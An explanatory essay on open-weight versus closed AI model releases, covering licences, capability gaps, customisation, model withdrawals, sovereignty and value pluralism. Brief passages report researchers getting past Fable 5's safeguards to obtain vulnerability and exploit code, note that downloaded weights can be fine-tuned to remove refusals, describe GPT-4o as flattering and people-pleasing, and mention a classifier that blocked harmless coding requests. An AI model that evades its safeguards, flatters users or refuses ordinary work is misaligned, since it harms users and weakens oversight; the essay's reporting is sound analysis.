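# Open and proprietary release of AI models: effects on reflectiveness, customisation and safety oversight

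## What a developer can release: weights, code, data, documents or access only

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to decide how much of a trained model to share. Some publish the finished model, so anyone with the right hardware can download, run and alter it. Others keep the model on their own computers and sell access over the internet. The choice affects whether people outside the company can examine and question the values that training puts into the model, how far they can adapt it to their own purposes, and who can notice harm and stop it. It also affects who makes money. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their income by selling access to models that nobody else has, while chip makers, cloud companies and several Chinese developers gain when capable models are freely available.

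Each step in developing an AI model produces something that the developer can publish or withhold separately. A model can therefore be partly open, although the words "open" and "closed" suggest only two options.

### Making a model, step by step

Pretraining comes first, and it starts from text: web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, trillions of words in all. The developer writes software to collect the text, throw out duplicates and junk, and cut the rest into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model begins as a large network of random numbers, its weights. A training program feeds it stretches of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time, so that the model gives a higher probability to whichever token actually comes next. Formally, the program looks for weights $w$ that make this quantity small:

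$$L(w) = -\sum_{t} \log p_w(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_w$ is the probability the model assigns to it given the preceding tokens. The formula has no term for truth or good behaviour, so the model learns whatever helps it predict the text, including the opinions and habits of the people who wrote it.

The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions; given a quiz question, it may well produce more quiz questions. Besides the weights, pretraining leaves the cleaned dataset, the code for processing data and training, a log of the run, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. Most developers keep nearly all of this private. One exception is Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, which makes the steps public for its Olmo model family. The Olmo Team's *Olmo 3* (2025) divides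 pretraining into three stages, each with its own public dataset: the main pretraining, "midtraining" on a smaller and more selective mix, and training on long documents.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Olmo 3 again goes through three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation, it trains on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and shifts probability towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and the training program rewards those that pass some check, such as a correct result in mathematics. Post-training shapes much of the manner, refusals and opinions that users notice in a model. The artefacts are a new set of weights, the examples and preference pairs, and the rules for rewards. Post-training can also start from a finished model. The Beijing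 company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Outsiders who fine-tune a downloaded model do the same kind of training on a smaller budget.

The last layer sits outside the weights. When a company offers the model as a service, it puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's input. The company can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon, and users often never see it. The company may also run filters, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block some of them. It can also keep records and close accounts. People who download the weights get the results of pretraining and post-training but none of this outer layer. They write their own system prompt and decide whether to run filters.

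### What each artefact lets an outsider do

Four models show how differently developers combine these pieces: Olmo 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude.

| Artefact | What an outsider can do with it | Which of the four offer it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model privately, keep it for good, fine-tune it, study its internal computations | Olmo 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Llama 3.1 |
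| Training code | Check how the developer processed data and trained; repeat the procedure on other data | Olmo 3 |
| Training data | Look for the origin of a fact or a slant; retrain without certain texts | Olmo 3 |
| Account of the method | Learn the technique and reuse it without the model | Olmo 3 in full; Llama 3.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in part |
| Statement of intended values | Compare the model's behaviour with what the developer meant | Claude |
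| Hosted access | Send requests and read answers, on the host's terms and for as long as the host allows | All four; Claude in no other way |

Olmo 3 is an example of a fully open release. Its developers publish the whole "model flow", meaning "every stage, checkpoint, data point, and dependency", so people can trace some of the model's behaviour back to its training. But the largest Olmo 3 has only 32 billion weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, almost ninety times as many, of which about 104 billion take part in any one step of computation. This is because the model is a "mixture of experts", a network that contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro fills 2.8 terabytes of memory. Anyone may download it, but running it takes a cluster of specialised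 chips, so most users will access it through a hosting company.

Models with released weights also differ in their licences. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, released in 2024, is restrictive. It requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and it prohibits a list of uses for everyone. Kimi's weights are less free than their reputation suggests. According to *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article from the Chinese financial news outlet Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), most of Kimi K3's licence follows the MIT licence, a short and very permissive text that lets people use, modify and sell the software. A further clause requires companies that sell access to models to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot AI once they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging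 Face lists a custom licence under that model's name.

Claude is a closed model because Anthropic does not release its weights. But Anthropic publishes a long document, which it calls a constitution, on the values and character it wants Claude to have, and OpenAI publishes a comparable Model Spec for its models. An outsider can therefore know more about the intended values of a closed model than about those of many models whose weights are free to download, but cannot inspect the closed model itself.

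### The quarrel over "open source"

For ordinary software, "open source" has had a settled meaning since the late 1990s, maintained by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation. Open-source software gives everyone four freedoms: to use, study, modify and share it without asking permission. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the developer must supply the source code, "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", and not just the compiled file that a computer runs. This requirement is hard to apply to AI models because nobody writes a model's weights by hand. According to the OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, when the organisation began work on the problem, nobody had a clear answer about the preferred form for modifying an AI system.

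Version 1.0 of the OSI's Open Source AI Definition, released on October 28, 2024, requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for processing data, training and running the system, and detailed information about the training data. That information must be sufficient "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", as quoted in *OSI AI* (2024), a critique of the definition. Developers must also share any training data that they are free to share. For data that is publicly viewable, or that others can obtain or buy, they must say where to get it. They may withhold data that they cannot lawfully pass on, such as patient records, but they must describe it closely enough for a hospital, say, to assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

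Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components or had incompatible licences. Three others, including BLOOM, would probably have passed with different legal terms. The OSI treats these results as a trial of the definition and does not certify anyone.

Meta publicly rejected the OSI's definition of open source AI, according to Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024). Meta had advertised Llama as open source without publishing its training data or using an OSI-compatible licence. Stefano Maffulli, then head of the OSI, had already complained that the open source name was being used for models like Llama, which he said held back experimentation, according to It's FOSS, a news site on free software. Meta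 had a commercial reason to want the label, but there is also a respectable argument for calling weights-only releases open source. People who want to change a model fine-tune its weights. Hardly anyone retrains from scratch, which costs far more and produces a different model anyway. On this view, the weights are the preferred form for modification. The usual reply is that a compiled program isn't open source just because compiling it was expensive.

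In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier calls the definition terrible because it allows secret training data, when for a neural network "the training data is the source code". The OSI disputes the analogy. Developers in its working groups had judged the code for training and data processing more important than the data for modifying a system. The OSI also argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, since privacy and copyright law stop developers from sharing much of the data they may lawfully train on, and the meaning of "public domain" varies by country.

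Asking what the openness is for resolves much of this dispute. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour can get a long way with weights and a fine-tuning script, but finding out why the model leans a certain way, or when a bias entered, requires the data and the checkpoints. Open Source Initiative material on open weights makes the same point about auditors. Schneier overstates the secrecy, given how much developers must disclose about data they withhold. But outsiders cannot check a description against a dataset they have never seen, so the objection holds for the freedom to study.

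Open Future, a European think tank, would have preferred a standard with tiers, like the Linux Foundation's three-level Model Openness Framework, and would have reserved "open source" for models whose data is also open. The analyst firm RedMonk proposes different names for different degrees of openness. "Open weights" would mean that the weights and code are under an OSI licence, and the less open "weights available" would mean that the licence restricts use. Under these terms, Llama is "weights available", and Kimi K3 is too on a strict reading.

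Usage has settled into a rough pattern. In the Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert reserves "open source" for models released with their weights, training data and code, and calls all other downloadable models "open weights". Lambert places Nvidia's Nemotron models between the two because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their data. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) draws the same line in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) and names ChatGPT and Claude as closed. Very few models meet the stricter standard. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none with the data recipe that the OSI wants. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no motive to understate the number. The definition may yet change, as the OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* reported in November 2026 on the first of a series of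 meetings about the definition's future.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi

OpenAI set the early precedents. In 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then published the weights in stages over nine months. In 2020 it described GPT-3's method in detail in a paper but offered the model only as a service. With GPT-4, in 2023, it also withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety in the technical report. Meta moved towards open weights. It gave LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, someone leaked the weights within days, and in July Meta published Llama 2 for commercial use. For the next year and a half, the notable open-weight models came mostly from Meta and the French company Mistral.

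The leading open-weight releases then came mostly from China. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and a paper on how it was trained. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Of the ten releases that Lambert lists as key from January 2025 to August 2026, gpt-oss is the only one from outside China. Meta launched Muse Spark, its successor to Llama, as a closed model in the spring of 2026, and many people read that as the end of American open weights. But by October Lambert counted Muse among the open-weight families, and by December other companies' comparisons included a model called Muse Spark Open.

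The early releases may not have mattered much in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that almost nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 (from the Chinese company Zhipu) and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

### The gap in December 2026

The strongest models on public sale are still closed and come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. How far open-weight models lag behind them matters for everything that depends on open weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1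 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4, 2026. Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, was 175 days behind, though it led the American open-weight models.

These figures show no steady trend, and each lag grows daily until a better open model arrives. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days. The model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

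Other measures put open models slightly further behind closed ones. Mozilla cites an average lag of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. It also computes a lag of 4.4 months from data by METR, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On Mozilla's fit, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$ times as long as open models can. For open models, task length doubles faster, every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it lasted. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer lag in hacking ability, of six to seven months.

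A single figure for the lag also hides considerable variation. Cloutier and colleagues warn against judging all models by one fixed set of tests, since every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Amazon's (2026) launch figures for Ergo show how much results depend on the test. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, both ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On a set of scientific computing tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9, Kimi 35.7 and Ergo 21.3. On a private set of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon had kept out of training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Using tasks from Amazon's businesses may favour Ergo over Kimi, but Amazon had no reason to favour Anthropic's model. The open models' parity on well-known public tests probably overstates how close they are to proprietary ones on unfamiliar work.

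Customers do not always need the most capable model, and open models are cheap. On September 1, 2026, closed models held the top four places on Artificial Analysis's main index and open models held the next four. Mozilla puts the best open model three points behind the leader at 60% of the price. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most heavily used models in August had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. That sample leans towards open models, because customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can buy from them directly. A more balanced survey of developers for Mozilla found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, which Mozilla attributes more to the tooling around them than to their ability.

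Releasing weights for free has also become a way to earn money. Amazon hopes that customers will want control over their own models. It released Ergo under its own licence, and The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) lists the licence terms among the trade-offs for business users. Moonshot sells access to Kimi and also wants a share of what other companies earn from it. According to 华尔街见闻, Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from hosting Kimi K3, and some smaller cloud companies have already signed similar agreements.

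## Customisation: what users can change and what a provider can take away

Customising a model means changing its behaviour, knowledge or values to suit a person, a group or a task. The common methods range from those that anyone with a chatbot account can use to those that give far more control but need more money, skill and computing power.

| Method | What the user changes | Who can do it | Who can take the result away |
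|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and prompts | Tone, role and rules for a conversation or product | Anyone with an account | The provider |
| Stored memory | Facts about the user that the service adds to later conversations | Anyone whose service offers it | The provider |
| Fine-tuning through a provider | The weights of a private copy on the provider's computers | Paying customers with good examples, for the models the provider selects | The provider |
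| Fine-tuning downloaded weights | Any of the weights | People with some programming skill and one graphics card, for small models | Nobody, once the user has a copy |
| Further pretraining | Knowledge of a language or field, from billions of words of new text | Companies, universities and governments with many chips | Nobody |
| Rebuilding from open data | Everything, including which texts the model learns from | Well-funded laboratories | Nobody |

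A few sentences in a prompt can change both what a model can say about a subject and how it says it, without any training. In August 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced part of Claude's system prompt. The passage supplies facts about events in June that were too recent for Claude's training data, and directs Claude to give a fair account of them without offering a personal opinion. But a prompt cannot supply an ability that the model lacks, and on a hosted service the company's instructions take priority over the user's.

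Fine-tuning a model through a provider can be mathematically the same as fine-tuning a downloaded one, but the provider keeps the new weights. It also decides which models customers may train and which examples it accepts. If it retires the underlying model, the customised version usually becomes unavailable too. People who fine-tune a downloaded model are bound only by its licence, and can give it different values or train away its refusals.

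Many national AI projects rely on further pretraining, which continues the original model's next-token training on new text. Starting from someone else's weights saves them most of the cost of a new model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, counts six national projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM. But further pretraining leaves in place much of what the model learned from its original developer. To be sure that a model never learned from certain texts, a user has to rebuild it without them. That requires access to the original training data, which Olmo 3 provides but most open-weight models do not.

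### Low-rank fine-tuning

A model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. In 2021 researchers at Microsoft published a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which leaves the original matrix $W$ alone and learns a correction to add to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$, the rank, is a small number that the user picks. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so the two can be added. Training usually begins with $B$ full of zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. The training program then adjusts only $A$ and $B$.

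A matrix of 4096 by 4096 holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ each have $4096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ numbers, so the user trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the full matrix. The smallest Llama 2 model, with about 7 billion weights, has 128 matrices of this size in its attention layers, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones. Correcting all 128 means training about 16.8 million numbers. At two bytes per number, the corrections take up about 34 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the model. A user can keep several correction files for different tasks and swap them, or permanently add $BA$ to $W$, so that the model runs at its original speed.

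The drawback is that the correction can push a layer's output in only $r$ independent directions. This is often enough to change a model's tone, format or habits, because the model already learned the abilities involved during pretraining and fine-tuning only has to redirect them. It works less well for teaching a large body of unfamiliar material, such as a language that hardly appeared in the original data. For that, people raise the rank or train all the weights.

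### What the hardware costs

LoRA's main benefit is that it reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning. Training every weight with a standard method takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, because the training program stores the weight itself, the latest adjustment and running averages of past ones. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that Willison was running on a laptop in November 2026, has 27 billion weights, so full fine-tuning would need about 432 gigabytes, the memory of several data-centre chips. Compressed to half a byte per weight, the model takes up 13.5 gigabytes, and a single graphics card with 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory can train a low-rank correction on top of it. Rental prices vary, but at $3 an hour for a data-centre chip, a ten-hour training run costs $30, which is usually less than the cost of writing a few thousand good examples.

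The strongest open models need far more hardware. Low-rank training reduces the number of weights that change, but the whole model must still be in memory, including all the sub-networks of a mixture of experts, since any token may use any of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 2.8 terabytes, would fill twenty chips with 141 gigabytes each, leaving almost no memory for users' text. At the same $3 an hour per chip, they would cost $60 an hour, or about $525,000 for a year of continuous running. Full fine-tuning would take about 45 terabytes and more than 300 chips.

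This shuts out individuals, schools, most small companies and many university departments. They can adapt a smaller model, or pay a hosting company to run the large one with their corrections added. If they pay a host, they have a provider again, although they can take their corrections to another host.

### Assurance that a model will stay the same

Many users care more about knowing that a model won't change than about being able to change it. A hospital that has spent months testing a model on its own records may not want to alter it, but it needs to keep using the version it tested. Researchers who want others to repeat their experiments also need the model to stay the same. Hosted services can offer many settings but very little assurance of this. A downloaded model stays the same unless the user changes it, which helps even users who never fine-tune.

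Some arrangements give users partial control over which model version they use. Developers who reach models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, can often specify a dated version. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations can turn on some older models "for a limited transition period". These arrangements last only as long as the provider maintains them. However, a model that stays unchanged has no information about recent events and keeps its flaws until its owner finds and repairs them.

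### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's standard model for more than a year. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many paying customers objected that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said it brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

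The reprieve lasted about six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Users who had campaigned online under the tag #keep4o protested again, but this time the company went ahead with the removal.

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure probably understates users' attachment to the model. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI had also restored the model only for paying subscribers, who had to select it over newer models. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, most of the people counted could not have chosen GPT-4o.

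The company also said that it had built what people missed into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, along with base styles such as "Friendly" and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These settings increase customisation, but they adjust a different model, and someone who valued GPT-4o's way of writing could not recover it with a control for warmth. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that one of the replacements, GPT-5.1, left ChatGPT on March 11, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

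Both models stayed available through the API, so developers could keep building products with GPT-4o. The withdrawal mainly affected people who could not program or did not want to, including any who had talked to GPT-4o every evening.

GPT-4o is a hard case because it had a serious fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes its style as complacent and people-pleasing, and says that some people had grown attached to it. A model that flatters people may do the most harm to those most attached to it. Had OpenAI published the weights, users could have kept GPT-4o permanently, and neither the company nor a regulator could have taken it away from someone it was hurting. This is a good argument for somebody having the power to withdraw a model. It is a weaker defence of OpenAI's decision, because the announcement justified the retirement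 by low usage and better replacements, not by harm to users, and gave users fifteen days' notice.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

With GPT-4o the company made the decision itself. In June 2026 the US government made it for Anthropic.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on June 9, Fable for general use and the less restricted Mythos for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. On June 12, the US government ordered the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other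 models remained available.

The government has not published the order, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets the department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China involving particular customers, but an order covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

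Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several less capable models, including Moonshot's earlier open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration code. If that is right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the suspension withheld. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government published neither its evidence nor its reasoning, so outsiders could not judge which side was right.

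On June 26 the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Anthropic restored Fable on July 1, after customers had been without it for 18 days, and added a new classifier, a small program that checks requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also stopped more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging, and sent them to an older model instead.

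The practical damage was probably modest, because the models had been on sale for only three days and customers could use Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the meantime. The precedent matters more, because Anthropic had to cut its customers off even though it objected to the order and had every commercial reason to keep supplying them. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* concludes that the US government had in effect found a "kill switch". No such order could have stopped people from running a model they had already downloaded. That would protect a hospital from an arbitrary order, but it would also let a criminal evade a justified one, so whether it counts in favour of open weights depends on how dangerous the model is.

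In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) treat three moves by foreign competitors as responses to the order. The Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 the next day under the permissive MIT licence, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later, and Japan's Sakana AI advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The order can have influenced only the timing and marketing, because a model like GLM-5.2 cannot be trained overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the rise of Chinese open-weight models on the routing service OpenRouter, from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have had other causes, such as price, because it began long before June.

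### Do open weights prevent dependence?

Supporters of open weights draw a general argument from cases like these. People, companies and governments increasingly rely on AI models, and anyone who can withdraw or alter a model has power over its users. With closed models, that power belongs to a few companies and the governments with authority over them. But nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and many companies can host them, so users can leave a supplier that treats them badly. Open weights should therefore reduce dependence and keep control of AI from concentrating in a few hands. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter published by Nvidia, makes the commercial case that customers do not want to "become locked into a single provider".

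GPT-4o and Fable 5 both support the claim that withdrawal gives a provider power, though how much depends on the alternatives. A company that uses a model through ordinary prompts can move to a rival's model in days, and competition among three strong closed developers already limits what any one of them can do. Moving is harder for customers who have fine-tuned a model or tested it at length. Switching between the three also offers no protection from the US government, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the administration extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well. Foreign governments therefore have a stronger reason than most private customers to want open weights. Many already seek AI sovereignty, which Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes as control over how AI is built, deployed and governed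 within their borders.

Users can always change hosts if a model is under the MIT licence. They may have less choice with Kimi K3, because Moonshot's terms require large hosting companies to make a deal with the developer, which therefore keeps some control over who may offer the model and at what price.

A more serious difficulty is that running the weights takes computers, and the hardware figures above mean that most users of the largest open models will rent them from a cloud company. A handful of firms own most of the cloud and design most of the chips. The think tank CEPA argues that as Chinese and American models approach parity, computing power becomes the deciding factor. Open weights may then move market power from model developers to Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon without spreading it much further, which gives these companies a reason to support them. But a customer who can choose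 between several hosts for one model is still better placed than a customer with only one, and small models that run on a laptop avoid the problem. Open weights protect people well from the developer of a particular model but do much less about the concentration of chips and data centres.

Open weights also do little to reduce the lead of the best laboratories. If power comes from having abilities that nobody else has, the free availability of older models does not weaken a developer with a much stronger private one. Open weights guarantee everyone a certain level of ability, but that level is worth less the further it falls below the best.

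### Reliance on Chinese models

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so governments that adopt them to escape American control may end up relying on China. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that uncritical adoption replaces one dependency with another. At a panel in Washington in June, reported in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), an analyst named Weinstein feared a "Huawei model on steroids", in which poorer countries come to rely on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems. Saif Khan, another speaker, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin".

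In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Sharma compares free model weights to the subsidised telephone network equipment that Chinese companies sold twenty years ago to countries that could not otherwise afford it. Ethiopia came to depend on its network and needed years, and a rival Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. Sharma thinks free weights now attract customers in the same way, and that those customers go on to buy the costly systems needed to make the weights useful.

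The comparison with a telephone network fits model weights less well than it fits the data centres, chips and support around them. A telephone network needs its maker's spare parts and updates, while a copied model runs on any maker's suitable chips. German and Italian regulators acted against DeepSeek's app because it sent users' data to China, but the Atlantic Council notes that open models on hardware the user owns "do not send anything anywhere". The model still has whatever slant its training gave it. A country becomes dependent in the way Ethiopia did when it buys the data centres, chips and support from the same place as the model.

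National projects built on other people's weights need a new base model every year or so, but they have no say in whether one is released. The newsletter consensusdrift notes that many will have to look elsewhere if Meta keeps its best future models closed. Mozilla's figures are that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 5.5 months and that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. If these hold, a government that stopped updating its model would, after one year, be limited to tasks about one-eighth as long as those the best closed models could handle ($2^{(12+4.4)/5.5} \approx 8$).

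China's government has begun to seek a say in this supply. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, including a possible ban on public release (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026). That same month President Xi Jinping called for more open source and for AI that is secure and controllable, but many observers noticed only the call for open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, interprets the two calls as a standing policy of insisting on both development and security, even where they conflict.

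On October 16 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites and apps (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. The ministry also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. Public consultation ran until November 15.

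The exemptions protect what people have already downloaded but barely cover future releases. If Beijing applied such rules strictly, foreigners could still use new Chinese models through hosted services, which a government can switch off, but they could not download the weights. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights? Implications for AI Sovereignty* (October 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sees the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes the calmer view that Beijing is not stopping the releases but is making clear that it can. Events so far fit that view, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, during the consultation.

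A government that wants open weights without relying on China can use models from Mistral, Nvidia or Amazon, but it gives up some capability. On the day Amazon released Ergo, the model was 84 days further behind the best closed models than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was, by Raschka's measure.

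## Value pluralism: whether open models carry more varied values

Retraining a model mostly benefits whoever does it, but supporters of open weights also expect a wider effect. If churches, ministries, companies and hobbyists can all adapt models, the AI systems in use should together reflect more of the values people hold than the products of three American companies would. Researchers call this value pluralism. Whether open weights produce it is largely an empirical question, and much of the evidence so far is discouraging.

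### Three kinds of pluralism in one model

In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three kinds of pluralism that a single model can have. Each kind would lead a model to respond differently to a contested question, such as whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients die.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public treats as acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population agree with it. On assisted dying, the model would set out the argument from a patient's right to decide, the religious objection to taking life, and the fear that disabled and elderly people will feel pressured to choose death. Somebody has to decide which answers to include,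 and a careless selection gives weak views the same standing as strong ones.

A steerable model adopts an outlook when the user asks for it. For example, it should be able to discuss assisted dying from a secular liberal's premises, or argue against it from premises that a Catholic moral theologian would recognise. A model that uses the theologian's vocabulary but returns to its usual conclusion is not steerable in this sense. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels invite stereotypes, and that someone must decide which outlooks to rule out.

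A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some chosen population gives it. Suppose 65% of a country's adults favour legal assisted dying, 25% oppose it and 10% are unsure. If asked a thousand times for a one-word answer, the model should answer in favour about 650 times. A researcher who wants to simulate a survey needs this behaviour. It works badly for giving advice, because a patient who asks once gets an opinion picked at random, and because the model repeats the population's prejudices as often as people hold them.

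A model can be easy to customise without making society more pluralistic. If a hundred million people use the same adjustable assistant, and nearly all of them keep the default settings or change only its tone, they will nearly all hear the same outlook. Conversely, ten rigid models with different outlooks would make a fairly plural society, provided people used all ten. The claim that open weights increase pluralism is about this whole population of models and users, so showing that somebody could adapt a model is not enough to establish it.

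### The argument for openness

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Communities differ in the values they want from AI.
2. Open weights let a community give a model its own values.
3. Communities have the means to do this, and they do it.
4. The adapted models really differ from one another in their values.
5. People use them.

If all five hold, open release makes the AI that people actually meet more varied. The premises get weaker as the list goes on.

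### Values differ inside countries

The best evidence on what people want comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked the best of four answers to each. One answer was balanced, two were at opposite ends of a scale of values, and the fourth was the default output of Meta's Llama 3.3.

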